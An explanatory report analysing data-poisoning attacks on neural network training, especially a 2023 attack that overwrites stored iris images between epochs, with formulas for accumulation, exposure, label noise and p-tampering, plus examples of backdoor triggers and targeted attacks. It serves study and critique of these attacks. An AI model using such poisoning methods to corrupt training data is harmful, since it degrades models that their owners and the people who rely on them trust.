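# Gradient-free data poisoning between training epochs: how it works and what it requires

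## What is data poisoning, and what does "between epochs" mean?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves worse, or as the attacker wants. In most published attacks, the attacker puts corrupted examples into a dataset before the victim starts training on it. A less studied variant takes place during training. Neural networks usually train by going over the same dataset several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. An attacker who can reach the stored dataset can alter part of it between epochs, after one pass ends and before the next begins. Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues describe the clearest published case in *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (2023). They tampered with photographs of irises during the training of three image classifiers, without computing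 any of the networks' gradients, the quantities that steer training.

### The training loop

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and usually written θ. A network for iris recognition takes an image x and gives a probability for each person the image might show. The training set is a list of examples, each pairing an image xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the correct answer. Training starts from random weights and then repeats four steps.

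1. The program draws a batch, a small group of B examples, from the stored training set.
2. It runs each image through the network and compares the output with the label. A loss function ℓ turns the mismatch into a number, which is large when the network gave the correct label a low probability. The loss of the batch is the average, L(θ) = (1/B) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ).
3. It computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, ∇L. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
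4. It moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

An epoch ends when the program has gone through all the batches. With 1,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes ten updates. Ten epochs take a hundred updates, and each image passes through the network ten times. Programs normally draw the batches at random because the gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the whole training set, although the gradient of any single batch can be far from it (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*).

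*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner with a single weight, θ, which is its estimate of the average of a series of numbers. Without the paper's penalty term, the loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)², its gradient with respect to θ is θ − z, and the update is θ ← θ + η(z − θ). Suppose the current estimate is 4, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the next number is 10. The estimate moves to 4.6. If an attacker has replaced the 10 with a 0, it moves to 3.6 instead. The attacker has altered the weight through the learner's ordinary update, without changing its program.

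In this field, "gradient" can also refer to how the loss would change if a pixel of the input changed slightly. This is the gradient with respect to the input, and many attackers use it to decide which pixels to alter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.

### What poisoners want

One of the three aims of data poisoning is to make the model worse in general or to slow its training. This is called an availability attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an example involving the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker fills messages that will be labeled "spam" with words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages, the filter gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

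A targeted attack changes the model's answer on chosen inputs and leaves its other behaviour mostly unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a speech recognition system misidentify one digit when one particular person says it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker adds a red pixel above every tank in a set of training images. The trained model then mistakes other objects for tanks when a red pixel appears above them. Targeted attacks and backdoors are hard to notice in ordinary testing because the model can still score well on normal inputs. An availability attack that succeeds on a large scale is easier to notice because it lowers the overall accuracy that ordinary testing measures.

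Papers use different names for these attacks. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, call the first kind of poisoning indiscriminate. Shumailov and colleagues use "availability" mainly for attacks on the time and effort of training, and classify a loss of accuracy under "integrity". Al-qudah and colleagues call their own attack non-targeted, meaning that it aims to cause faulty output in general rather than for a particular person or image. This report calls it an availability attack.

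Poisoning also happens outside laboratories. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements from them. They also report that companies deploying machine learning rank poisoning as their largest security concern. Attackers usually introduce corrupted data while the victim is collecting it. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a data-gathering program to find, or send it directly to a service that learns from submissions. These methods are of little use to an attacker who wants to act between epochs, because by then the victim has finished collecting the data and holds it inside its own training system.

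### What the attacker knows

Security researchers also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the data, a gray-box attacker knows some of it, and a black-box attacker knows none of it. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assume a white-box attacker who knows every training example and the order in which they arrive, the type of model, the training algorithm with all its settings, and any defences the victim uses. Researchers make such strong assumptions partly to study the worst case, since a defence that works against this attacker should also work against one who knows less.

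The boundary between gray-box and black-box attacks is less settled. Cinà and colleagues note that papers often use "black-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge, enough to train a surrogate model that helps predict how the victim model will respond. Al-qudah and colleagues define the terms by access to the network and the data: a white-box attacker has full access to both, a gray-box attacker to one of them, and a black-box attacker to neither. They class their attack as gray-box because the attacker can reach the data structures that hold the training images but doesn't need to know anything about the network's design.

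Labels such as "black-box" describe only what an attacker knows, not how much access the attacker has. The black-box attacker in Shumailov and colleagues' work starts with no information about the model or the data, but sits inside the victim's data pipeline, sees every batch and decides what the model receives next. Tampering between epochs therefore requires very little knowledge but a great deal of access, which few outsiders could get.

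### Before training or during it

A static attacker alters the data once, before training, while a dynamic attacker alters it repeatedly during training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, note that a static attacker has to insert the poisoned examples beforehand and can't intervene once the victim starts feeding them to the model in random order.

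Over ten epochs the two kinds of attacker have these openings:

```
epoch:      1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
static:   ^
between:      ^   ^   ^   ^   ^   ^   ^   ^   ^
```

In a ten-epoch run, the static attacker can tamper with the data only before epoch 1, while the between-epoch attacker has nine opportunities, one in each gap between epochs. Tampering after epoch 10 would change the stored data but not the model. Al-qudah and colleagues tampered after every epoch in some runs and only after the first epoch in others, so the first epoch always ran on clean data.

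The gaps between epochs are useful to an attacker because the training program returns to the same stored examples. In a ten-epoch run, an image altered between epochs 3 and 4 goes through the network three times intact and seven times altered, provided that the program rereads the altered copy rather than fetching a fresh one. The amount of poisoned data the model sees therefore depends on when examples are altered as well as how many. If a static attacker alters 10 per cent of a dataset before training, 10 per cent of everything the model sees is altered. Pang and colleagues describe a case in which the model trains for 40 clean epochs and then for two more with every example altered. Only about 4.8 per cent of all the examples fed to the model are then altered.

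The term "dynamic" can mean that an attacker acts repeatedly, or that it watches the model and fits each alteration to the model's current state. The dynamic attacker that Bose and colleagues define does both, and they cite earlier work showing that such attackers can be significantly more powerful than static ones. The attacker in the 2023 paper only acts repeatedly. Each round, it selects a new sample of images and alters them without consulting the network. Because the earlier findings concern attackers who adapt to the model, they give little reason to expect that this one does more harm than a static attacker with the same amount of altered data.

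### Where the idea came from

Al-qudah and colleagues presented their paper at the IEEE International Conference on Communications in Rome in 2023. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their attack was the first to run between training epochs and to target the data structures that hold the examples during training. They named one predecessor, *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021), which they called the first attack aimed directly at the training phase. *FooBaR* proposed using hardware faults to disturb a network's internal computation during training, leaving the training data intact.

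The theory of tampering during learning is much older than that. It goes back to Valiant (1985), who let each example that a learner requests be wrong in any way, with a fixed probability, in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*. Kearns and Li developed this model of malicious noise in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their version allows a dynamic, white-box adversary with unlimited computing power, which can choose each bad example based on the learner's current internal state.

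In 2017 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied a restricted version called p-tampering, in which the attacker gets to replace each incoming example with independent probability p. The replacement must have a correct label. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) observes that this condition lets the attacker claim the example was genuine.

The next papers studied online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the model updates on each. Wang and Chaudhuri considered an attacker who knows the whole sequence in advance and can modify a limited number of examples. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) considered an attacker who does not know which examples will come next. This attacker sees the current model and the current example, and alters the example while planning for future ones based on estimates.

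Three further attacks came closer to ordinary neural network training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) compromised the loss computation in the training code so that it created poisoned inputs "on the fly" while the stored data stayed clean. Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can damage a model, or plant a backdoor in it, just by changing the order or selection of genuine examples. Pang and colleagues' attacker prepared a model with a series of slightly altered batches, which caused little visible loss of accuracy, then ruined it with one more batch.

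The 2023 paper has sixteen references but cites only FooBaR from this list, so its account of the history is too short. Breier and colleagues claimed only the first *fault* attack on the training phase, which is narrower than the credit they received. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had interfered with training a year earlier.

The claim about epochs is better supported, if read narrowly. None of the earlier attackers rewrites stored examples between epochs and lets the changes accumulate, so that seems to have been new in 2023. Shumailov and colleagues come closest, since their attacker collects the data during the first epoch and interferes afterwards, but it changes only the order of the examples, not their content. In the online papers, each example normally arrives once, so the attacker has no stored set to return to. Altering data during learning was not new, and the 2023 attacker is in one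 respect simpler than the one Kearns and Li imagined, which could read the learner's internal state before choosing each error.

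## How does the attack work, step by step?

The attacker works on the stored images and never touches the network. Al-qudah and colleagues start from a training set of s image-label pairs (x, y). The attacker fixes two numbers in advance. The per-round fraction, α, is the share of the training set to alter in one round of tampering. The round interval, β, is the number of epochs between rounds. Training and tampering then alternate:

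1. The victim's program trains for one epoch on clean data.
2. The attacker draws α × s examples at random from the stored set. The same example can't come up twice in one draw.
3. The attacker applies an alteration, written g, to each chosen image.
4. The attacker saves each altered image over the stored version and leaves its label alone.
5. The program trains for β more epochs on the stored set, altered images included.
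6. The attacker goes back to step 2 and makes a fresh draw, and so on until training ends.

In each round, the attacker replaces α × s pairs (x, y) with pairs (g(x), y). The pairs are drawn without regard to their labels, so the attacker doesn't need to read the labels, and the tampering affects everyone in the dataset alike.

The iris dataset contains 37,912 images of the left and right eyes of 48 people. Al-qudah and colleagues set aside 100 images per person for testing, which left 33,112 for training, though they also mention cross-validation, which may have made the training set smaller. If they trained on all 33,112, the attacker would alter about 1,656 images per round with α at 5 per cent and about 6,622 with α at 20 per cent.

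### The two alterations

Al-qudah and colleagues define g pixel by pixel. For the pixel at position (u, v),

g(x) = x′(u, v) if (u, v) lies inside the chosen area, and x(u, v) otherwise,

where x′ is some other image. Everything inside the area comes from x′, and everything outside it stays as it was. They tried two versions and never combined them in one run.

In patching, the area is small, and x′ is a photograph of a human eye, chosen because it resembles the training images. The size and position of the patch are random, with no attempt to find the most damaging ones. The paper doesn't give a range for the size or specify whether all the patches came from the same photograph. The word "physical" in the paper's title refers only to patches that show real objects. The attacker edits stored pixels and puts nothing in front of a camera.

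In whole-image replacement, the area is the entire picture, and x′ is an image drawn at random from the training set. Suppose the stored example is a photograph of person 12's eye, labeled "12". Patching pastes in a piece of another eye but leaves most of person 12's eye visible. Whole-image replacement might swap the photograph for one of person 31's eye and keep the label "12".

The paper calls these local perturbations (P) and global perturbations (R). One sentence in the results uses P for the global version, which must be a mistake, since the paper elsewhere reports its largest effects for R.

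Al-qudah and colleagues argue that a filter would have trouble blocking either alteration. Patching changes only a small part of each image, and replacement uses genuine training images in a way they compare to augmentation. Augmentation is the routine practice of varying training images, for example by flipping or cropping them, so that the network learns from more diverse examples.

The comparison fits patching better than replacement. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced an augmentation method that cuts a rectangle out of one training image and fills the hole with the same region of another. Its pixel formula is the same as the one for g. But CutMix also adjusts the label, so a picture that is one-quarter cat and three-quarters dog is labeled 0.25 cat and 0.75 dog. It makes a new random combination each time the network trains on a batch, which leaves the stored images intact.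 The 2023 attacker keeps the old label and overwrites the stored image.

Leaving the label unadjusted may not matter much. Yun and colleagues also tested a variant of CutMix that gives the combined picture only the label of the image that fills more of it. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, this variant had an error rate of 15.89 per cent, against 16.45 per cent without pasting and 14.47 per cent for ordinary CutMix. An older method, CutOut, masks a random region of each image to regularize the model, according to *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026). In Yun and colleagues' tests, CutOut lowered the error slightly on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and raised it very slightly on CIFAR-100.

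Pasting a small patch and keeping the label is therefore not harmful in itself. If patching does damage in the 2023 attack, it is more likely because the patches stay in place and build up, or because some cover the iris, the part the network needs.

### When the rounds take place

Al-qudah and colleagues define β, the "attack frequency coefficient", as determining the number of rounds. In the two cases they describe, β behaves as an interval, so a larger β means fewer rounds. With β = 1 the attacker strikes after every epoch, and with β equal to the number of epochs the attacker strikes once, after the first. The same confusion appears in the results, where they report a "positive correlation" between β and the attack's effectiveness although the lower value of β did more harm.

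Even as an interval, β needs interpretation. An interval of ten epochs would normally put the first round after epoch 10, when training is over. The two cases are consistent if the first round always comes after epoch 1 and later rounds follow every β epochs. In a ten-epoch run, β = 3 would then mean useful rounds after epochs 1, 4 and 7. The paper gives results only for the two extremes, so its findings don't depend on how the values in between work.

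All the runs lasted ten epochs, so β = 1 gives nine rounds that can affect the model.

### Why the alterations accumulate

Each round leaves the earlier alterations in place and adds new ones. Here is a possible run with ten images and α at 20 per cent, so that the attacker alters two images per round:

```
image:     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10   altered
epoch 1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .    0
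epoch 2    .  .  x  .  .  .  .  x  .  .    2
epoch 3    .  .  x  .  x  .  .  x  .  .    3
epoch 4    x  .  x  .  x  .  .  x  .  x    5
```

The first draw picked images 3 and 8. The second picked 5 and 8, so it added only one newly altered image. The third picked 1 and 10. After three rounds of 20 per cent, half the images were altered.

The general formula follows from the chance that an image escapes. In one round, an image has probability α of being in the draw and 1 − α of escaping it. If the draws are independent, the chance of escaping k rounds in a row is (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times. The tampered share, ρ, is the share of the stored set that has been altered by a given point, and its expected value after k rounds is

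ρ = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

When α is 20 per cent, the share of intact images falls to 80 per cent after one round, 64 per cent after two and 51 per cent after three. The table gives the tampered share for each value of α in the paper.

| α | after 1 round | after 3 rounds | after 5 rounds | after 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 61% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 77% |
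| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 87% |

These are averages, but with 33,112 images the actual share would almost always fall within a percentage point of them.

The paper supports both of the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that each draw is independent of the earlier ones, and Al-qudah and colleagues state that an image can be chosen again in a later round. If the attacker avoided images that were already altered, the tampered share would grow faster, and five rounds of 20 per cent would cover the whole set. The formula also assumes that the changes persist, and they write that the altered images accumulate in the training set. If the victim's program fetched clean originals before every epoch, the tampered share could never exceed α.

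The formula counts an image with a tiny patch the same as one that the attacker has replaced entirely. It also does not account for repeated hits. With α at 20 per cent, about 30 per cent of the images would have been hit exactly once after nine rounds, and 56 per cent at least twice. In the patching version, that 56 per cent would carry two or more patches, some of them overlapping. A second hit matters less in the replacement version, because it usually swaps one wrong picture for another.

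Al-qudah and colleagues stopped at 20 per cent because, they write, this is typically the highest poisoning percentage in the literature. They cite *Manipulating Machine Learning* by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), which covers attacks on linear regression, a method for predicting numbers. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20 per cent. One reason they give is that an attacker can realistically control only a small fraction of the participants in, for example, a crowdsourcing project. In their paper, however, the percentage is the attacker's share of the whole training set. The attacker adds new data points before training begins, and the genuine ones remain.

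In the 2023 attack, the 20 per cent share applies to a single round, and each alteration destroys the stored original, so alterations accumulate. If the attacker strikes after every epoch, the total passes 20 per cent in the fifth round at α = 5 per cent, in the third at 10 per cent, and in the second at 15 and 20 per cent. Keeping the total at 20 per cent after nine rounds would require an α of about 2.4 per cent. The single-round runs stay within the 20 per cent convention, but the nine-round runs go well beyond it.

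### How much altered data the network sees

The tampered share is the fraction of the stored set that has been altered at one moment. But the network learns from every epoch, including the early ones, when most of the images were still intact. Exposure is a fairer measure of how much altered data the network was trained on. It is the fraction of all images presented during training, counting repeats, that were altered.

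With β = 1, the network sees the data in epoch 1 after no rounds, in epoch 2 after one round, and so on up to epoch 10, after nine. For α = 20 per cent, the altered shares in the ten epochs are 0, 20, 36, 49, 59, 67, 74, 79, 83 and 87 per cent. Their average is about 55 per cent. In a run of T epochs the average works out as

exposure = 1 − [1 − (1 − α)^T] / (αT).

For ten epochs, this gives about 20 per cent exposure at α = 5 per cent, 35 at 10 per cent, 46 at 15 per cent and 55 at 20 per cent. A static attacker would have to alter 55 per cent of the images to match the exposure at α = 20 per cent.

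With a single round after the first epoch, the share stays at α for nine of the ten epochs, so the exposure is 0.9 × α, or 18 per cent when α is 20 per cent.

Moving from one round to nine at the same α triples the amount of altered data the network trains on, from 18 to 55 per cent. If the nine-round runs do more harm, the extra altered data could explain it, even if repeating the attack has no effect of its own.

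A better test of repetition would compare runs with similar exposure. The paper's closest pair is one round at α = 20 per cent, with 18 per cent exposure, and nine rounds at α = 5 per cent, with about 20 per cent. These runs differ mainly in timing. The altered share stays at 20 per cent from epoch 2 onwards in the single-round run, but rises from 5 per cent in epoch 2 to 37 per cent in epoch 10 in the nine-round run, so most of the exposure in the nine-round run comes late in training.

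### Right labels on the wrong pictures

Replacing a picture usually makes its label wrong, even though the attacker never edits the label. If the attacker draws a separate random replacement for each chosen example, and all 48 people have about the same number of images, the new picture will show someone other than the person named in the label about 47 times out of 48, or 98 per cent of the time. Assigning random labels to the original pictures would produce much the same mismatch, but no pictures would be lost.

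Researchers call random labels of this kind uniform or symmetric label noise. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) defines it as noise in which each example has a probability p of receiving a label drawn at random from all C classes. Some draws give the correct label, so the rate of wrong labels is η = p(C − 1)/C. For the iris attack, C is 48 and p is the tampered share. In the tenth epoch, η is about 36 per cent for α = 5 per cent and about 85 per cent for α = 20 per cent.

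That upper figure is high even for research on bad labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses rates from 10 to 50 per cent to imitate human annotators' mistakes, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues go up to 80 per cent. Still, the data contains a signal that a network can learn from, because the correct label remains the most common one for each person's pictures. At 85 per cent noise, about 15 per cent of the pictures of person 31 have the label "31", while each of the 47 wrong labels appears on fewer than 2 per cent of them.

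These calculations assume many different replacement images, but the paper's wording is ambiguous. Al-qudah and colleagues write that all the chosen examples are "replaced with another randomly selected image from the training set", which could mean a new image for each example or one image for the whole round.

Under the second reading, in the first round at α = 20 per cent, the attacker would write 6,622 copies of a single photograph into the training set, about 138 under each of the 48 names. After nine rounds, copies of at most nine photographs would fill 87 per cent of the set. Most of those copies would have wrong labels, but the conflicting labels would affect only those photographs, so a network could in principle learn to give no firm answer for them and still learn normally from the intact images. If the attacker used many different replacement photographs, the wrong labels would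 be attached to pictures from across the dataset.

The paper gives some support to each reading. In favor of the single-image reading, it predicts that replacement will produce a "highly redundant" training set and increase the risk of overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. But the paper also makes a comparison with augmentation, which fits the other reading better because augmentation is meant to add variety.

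The small loss of accuracy also slightly favours the single-image reading. The networks' F-scores, which measure how well they classify, fell by less than two percentage points on average. If replacement had made up to 85 per cent of the iris labels wrong, one might expect a much larger drop. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with cross-entropy, the same loss function as in the iris attack, fell from 93 to 33 per cent accuracy on a ten-category image set when 80 per cent of the labels were wrong. The comparison is weak evidence because that network trained for 120 epochs, which gave it far more time to memorize wrong labels than the ten epochs of the iris runs, and because the iris average also includes the patching runs and the runs with a single round.

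Al-qudah and colleagues list a public GitHub repository, dated October 2022, for their code. The paper doesn't make clear how many images each round of replacement used, but the code would show this.

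## Why does the attacker need no gradients?

The victim's training program computes the gradient from whatever examples it reads from storage. An attacker who changes those examples therefore changes the gradient and the resulting weight update, without having to know either. Knowing the gradient would help the attacker predict what a change will do and so choose a more damaging one, but the program will learn from the changed examples regardless.

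Suppose the attacker has altered a share ρ of the stored examples, picked at random. The average gradient over the stored set, taken with respect to the weights, then splits into two parts:

g = (1 − ρ) × g_clean + ρ × g_altered.

Here g_clean is the gradient on the original data, and g_altered is the average gradient on the altered examples. The intact examples still give g_clean on average because the attacker picked which examples to alter at random. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) write the gradient on poisoned data in this form in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, although their attacker adds examples instead of overwriting them. Since the program draws its batches at random, the expected update is θ ← θ − ηg.

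If a single weight has a clean gradient of −2 and an altered gradient of +3, training on the clean examples alone would raise it, and training on the altered ones alone would lower it. With ρ at 20 per cent, the combined gradient is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1, so the weight still rises, but at half the speed. At 40 per cent the two parts cancel and the weight doesn't change. At 50 per cent the gradient is +0.5 and the weight falls. In the iris runs with α at 20 per cent and a round after every epoch, the tampered share passes 50 per cent in the fourth round.

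The formula can also be written as g_clean + ρ × (g_altered − g_clean), so the disturbance depends on how much the altered gradient differs from the clean one. If the two are equal, the alteration has no effect on training. If the altered examples have an average gradient of zero, each step becomes shorter, as with a lower learning rate. An attacker who never looks at gradients can't tell in advance which of these cases applies.

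The formula describes one update from a given set of weights. As the weights move away from where clean training would have taken them, the gradient on the intact examples changes and often pulls them back. Training can settle only where the gradients on the intact and poisoned examples cancel. Lu and colleagues used this fact to design an attack. The attacker first picks a bad set of weights, then uses gradients to adjust the poisoned images until the mixed gradient at those weights is close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, three such images for every hundred clean ones lowered a network's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points.

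Even with gradients, an attacker can't always make up for a small share of poison. For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, Lu and colleagues proved that the attacker can't reach some sets of weights until the share of poison passes a threshold, however the examples are designed. This is because each example can exert only a limited pull towards those weights. Least-squares regression, which predicts numbers, has no such limit if the attacker may use arbitrarily extreme values, so any share above zero is enough.

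### Three meanings of "gradient-free"

Al-qudah and colleagues call their attack gradient-free because it does not need access to the gradients of the network under attack. That description fits three quite different kinds of attacker.

One kind of attacker follows a fixed rule, such as "replace 20 per cent of the images with others", and never checks the result. Another tries an alteration, measures an outcome such as the model's loss or its answers, and keeps what works. Some methods of this kind use the measurements to estimate a gradient. A third kind uses gradients, but not the victim's. This attacker trains a surrogate model, computes gradients on that, and hopes that the resulting alterations will also harm the victim.

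The 2023 attack needs no gradients because it follows a fixed rule. To explain the term "gradient-free", the paper cites the 2018 GenAttack paper, which has "gradient-free optimization" in its title, but the iris attacker doesn't optimise anything, including the patches, and never uses the loss.

A fixed rule is easy to apply. Al-qudah and colleagues used the same injection code on all three networks, and the attacker wouldn't need to see the victim's outputs. But the attacker also can't learn from a failed alteration or repeat a successful one. How much this weakens the attack depends on whether a simple rule happens to push training in a consistent direction.

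### Shifting an average

A simple rule works well against the single-weight learner of Bose and colleagues, which estimates an average. Its update can also be written as

θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηz,

where z is the next number. The expected estimate stops moving once it equals the average of the incoming numbers.

Suppose the genuine numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the attacker replaces a random 10 per cent of them with the value 10. The learner then receives numbers with an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Its estimate drifts from 0 to 1 and then fluctuates around 1. With η = 0.1, the expected estimate moves about two-thirds of the way in ten updates.

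The mixture formula gives the same answer. The gradient on a number z is θ − z, so it averages θ over the clean part and is θ − 10 on the altered part. The mixture is 0.9θ + 0.1(θ − 10) = θ − 1, which is zero when θ is 1.

Now suppose the attacker replaces the same 10 per cent with +10 or −10, chosen by a coin toss. These numbers are as extreme as before but average 0, so the estimate stays centred on 0 and only becomes more scattered. If the numbers are independent with variance σ², the variance of the estimate settles at ησ²/(2 − η). The table gives its square root, the standard deviation, which is a typical distance between the estimate and its centre.

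| Replacement for 10% of the numbers | Estimate settles around | Scatter at η = 0.1 | Scatter at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| +10 or −10 at random | 0 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| always 10 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

The victim can reduce the scatter by lowering the learning rate, but no learning rate removes the shift to 1. Alterations of the same size therefore do lasting damage if they all push the same way, but not if they cancel out.

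In this example the attacker needs no gradient to find the right direction, since anyone can see that large numbers raise an average. Seeing the learner's current estimate would help somewhat, because the attacker could then push it further from 0 on whichever side it was. With a neural network the right direction is much harder to see, because the attacker edits pixels and the damage depends on how those pixels affect millions of weights. Random edits to different images may largely cancel out, as the coin tosses do in this example. Gradients help an attacker mainly by showing which edits would add up.

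### Random labels

The effects of wrong labels accumulate, even when the attacker picks the labels at random. Suppose the attacker gives a fraction ε of the examples a label drawn at random from all K classes. Consider the pictures of one person, and suppose nothing in a picture shows whether its label is genuine.

The iris networks use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labeled class. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of a class is q − y, where q is the probability that the network gives to that class, and y is 1 if the label names the class and 0 otherwise. For the right class:

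- on the examples with genuine labels, the gradient is q − 1;
- on the examples with random labels, y is 1 only once in K times, so the average gradient is q − 1/K;
- the mixture is (1 − ε)(q − 1) + ε(q − 1/K) = q − (1 − ε + ε/K).

The mixture is zero when q = 1 − ε + ε/K, so this is the best-fitting probability for the right class. The same calculation gives ε/K for each wrong class. The right class is therefore more probable than each wrong one by 1 − ε, which stays above zero unless every label is random. A network that reaches the best fit still predicts the right person, but with less confidence.

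The table below is for the 48 people in the iris dataset. If each replaced picture were a separate random draw, the tampered share after nine rounds would be 37 per cent at α = 5 per cent and 87 per cent at α = 20 per cent. The last column gives the lowest average loss that any prediction can reach on the altered data.

| Fraction with random labels (ε) | Probability for the right person | Probability for each wrong person | Lowest possible loss |
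|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 90.2% | 0.2% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 80.4% | 0.4% | 1.25 |
| 37% | 63.8% | 0.8% | 2.05 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 2.58 |
| 87% | 14.8% | 1.8% | 3.70 |

A network that gave every person the same probability would have a loss of 3.87. At ε = 87 per cent, the lowest possible loss is almost as high, although the right person is still about eight times as likely as any other. If the attacker alters more data after every epoch, the lowest possible loss rises each time. The training loss can then go up even while the network gets better at telling people apart. This matters for the iris results, in which Al-qudah and colleagues treat a rising loss as a sign of damage.

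The derivation describes the best fit to a large amount of data. A short run can end before the network reaches that fit. A network can also memorise wrong labels, as probably happened in the long runs of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, which can make it do worse on new pictures.

Random labels make weak use of the attacker's access. If the attacker instead gave every altered picture of person 12 the label "31", the best-fitting probabilities for those pictures and the unaltered ones together would be 1 − ε for person 12 and ε for person 31. The network would then name the wrong person once ε passed 50 per cent, whereas with random labels even 87 per cent isn't enough to cause that. Using the same wrong label each time needs no gradients either, but it requires the attacker to read the labels, which the 2023 attacker doesn't do.

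The number of classes also affects how much of the data an attacker must change. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that with two classes, an attacker can make the training data useless by choosing every label at random, which changes only about half of them. With 48 classes, removing the signal this way would require changing nearly all the labels.

### Choosing examples by simulation

An attacker can also simulate how training will turn out and choose alterations for their effect, without computing a gradient. The theory of p-tampering shows how much this can achieve. Goldblum and colleagues trace the idea to 2014 work in cryptography. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody later extended it to attackers who tamper with whole training examples.

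The attacker can replace each incoming example with independent probability p, but any replacement must be correctly labeled. The attacker knows which examples are already in the training set but not which will come next, and wants the trained model to fail on one chosen input, the target. Let f be the trained model's loss on the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss depends on the training set and has mean μ and variance ν over random training sets.

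*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* describes two attacks. The simpler one, called p-resetting, works like this at each opening:

1. The attacker looks at the genuine example that has just arrived.
2. The attacker estimates the final loss on the target if this example stays. To do so, the attacker draws many random versions of the examples still to come, trains a copy of the learner on each complete set, and averages the losses on the target.
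3. The attacker keeps the example with a probability that rises with the estimated loss.
4. Otherwise the attacker draws a fresh genuine example and uses that, whatever it is.

In step 3, the probability of discarding the example is (1 − a)/(1 + pb), where a is the estimated loss with the example and b is the estimate before it arrived. Suppose p is 0.2 and b is 0.10. An example that raises the estimate to 0.12 has about a 14 per cent chance of staying, and one that lowers it to 0.08 has about a 10 per cent chance. This slight preference for examples that raise the estimated loss applies at every opening.

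The stronger attack, p-tampering proper, applies the same kind of test to each fresh example and keeps drawing until one passes. Neither attack uses a derivative. Both would work even if f could only be 0 or 1 and so had no useful gradient.

The effect of the p-tampering attack is to make each possible training set more or less likely, by the factor

(1 − p + pf) / (1 − p + pμ).

Training sets that lead to a high loss on the target become more common, and the others become rarer. Averaging f with these new probabilities gives an expected loss of

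μ + pν / (1 − p + pμ).

The denominator is never more than 1, so the attacker raises the expected loss by at least p × ν. For p-resetting the result is μ + pν/(1 + pμ), which is slightly lower because the attacker gets only one fresh draw. Both formulas assume exact estimates. With estimates from sampling, the attacker's result falls short of them by an amount that more computation can make as small as desired. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size and the required accuracy.

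For example, p might be 0.2 and the learner might fail on the target 10 per cent of the time. If the training set alone determines whether the model fails, f is either 0 or 1, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The p-tampering attack then adds 0.2 × 0.09/0.82, or about 2.2 percentage points, raising the failure rate to about 12.2 per cent. The p-resetting attack raises it to about 11.8 per cent. Even with p at 0.5, p-tampering raises it only to about 18 per cent. These figures are guaranteed minimums for any learner, so an attack on a particular learner may do better.

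The variance matters because the attacker can only affect outcomes that depend on the data. If the model never fails on the target, no choice of genuine examples will make it fail. If it fails 10 per cent of the time purely because of its random starting weights, the average loss is the same for every training set, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

### The cost of simulation

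These attackers need no gradients, but to run the simulations they must be able to draw genuine examples, run the victim's learning algorithm, and test the result on the target. The 2023 attacker, who knows nothing about the network's design, could do none of this, so the theorems don't show that the iris attack works.

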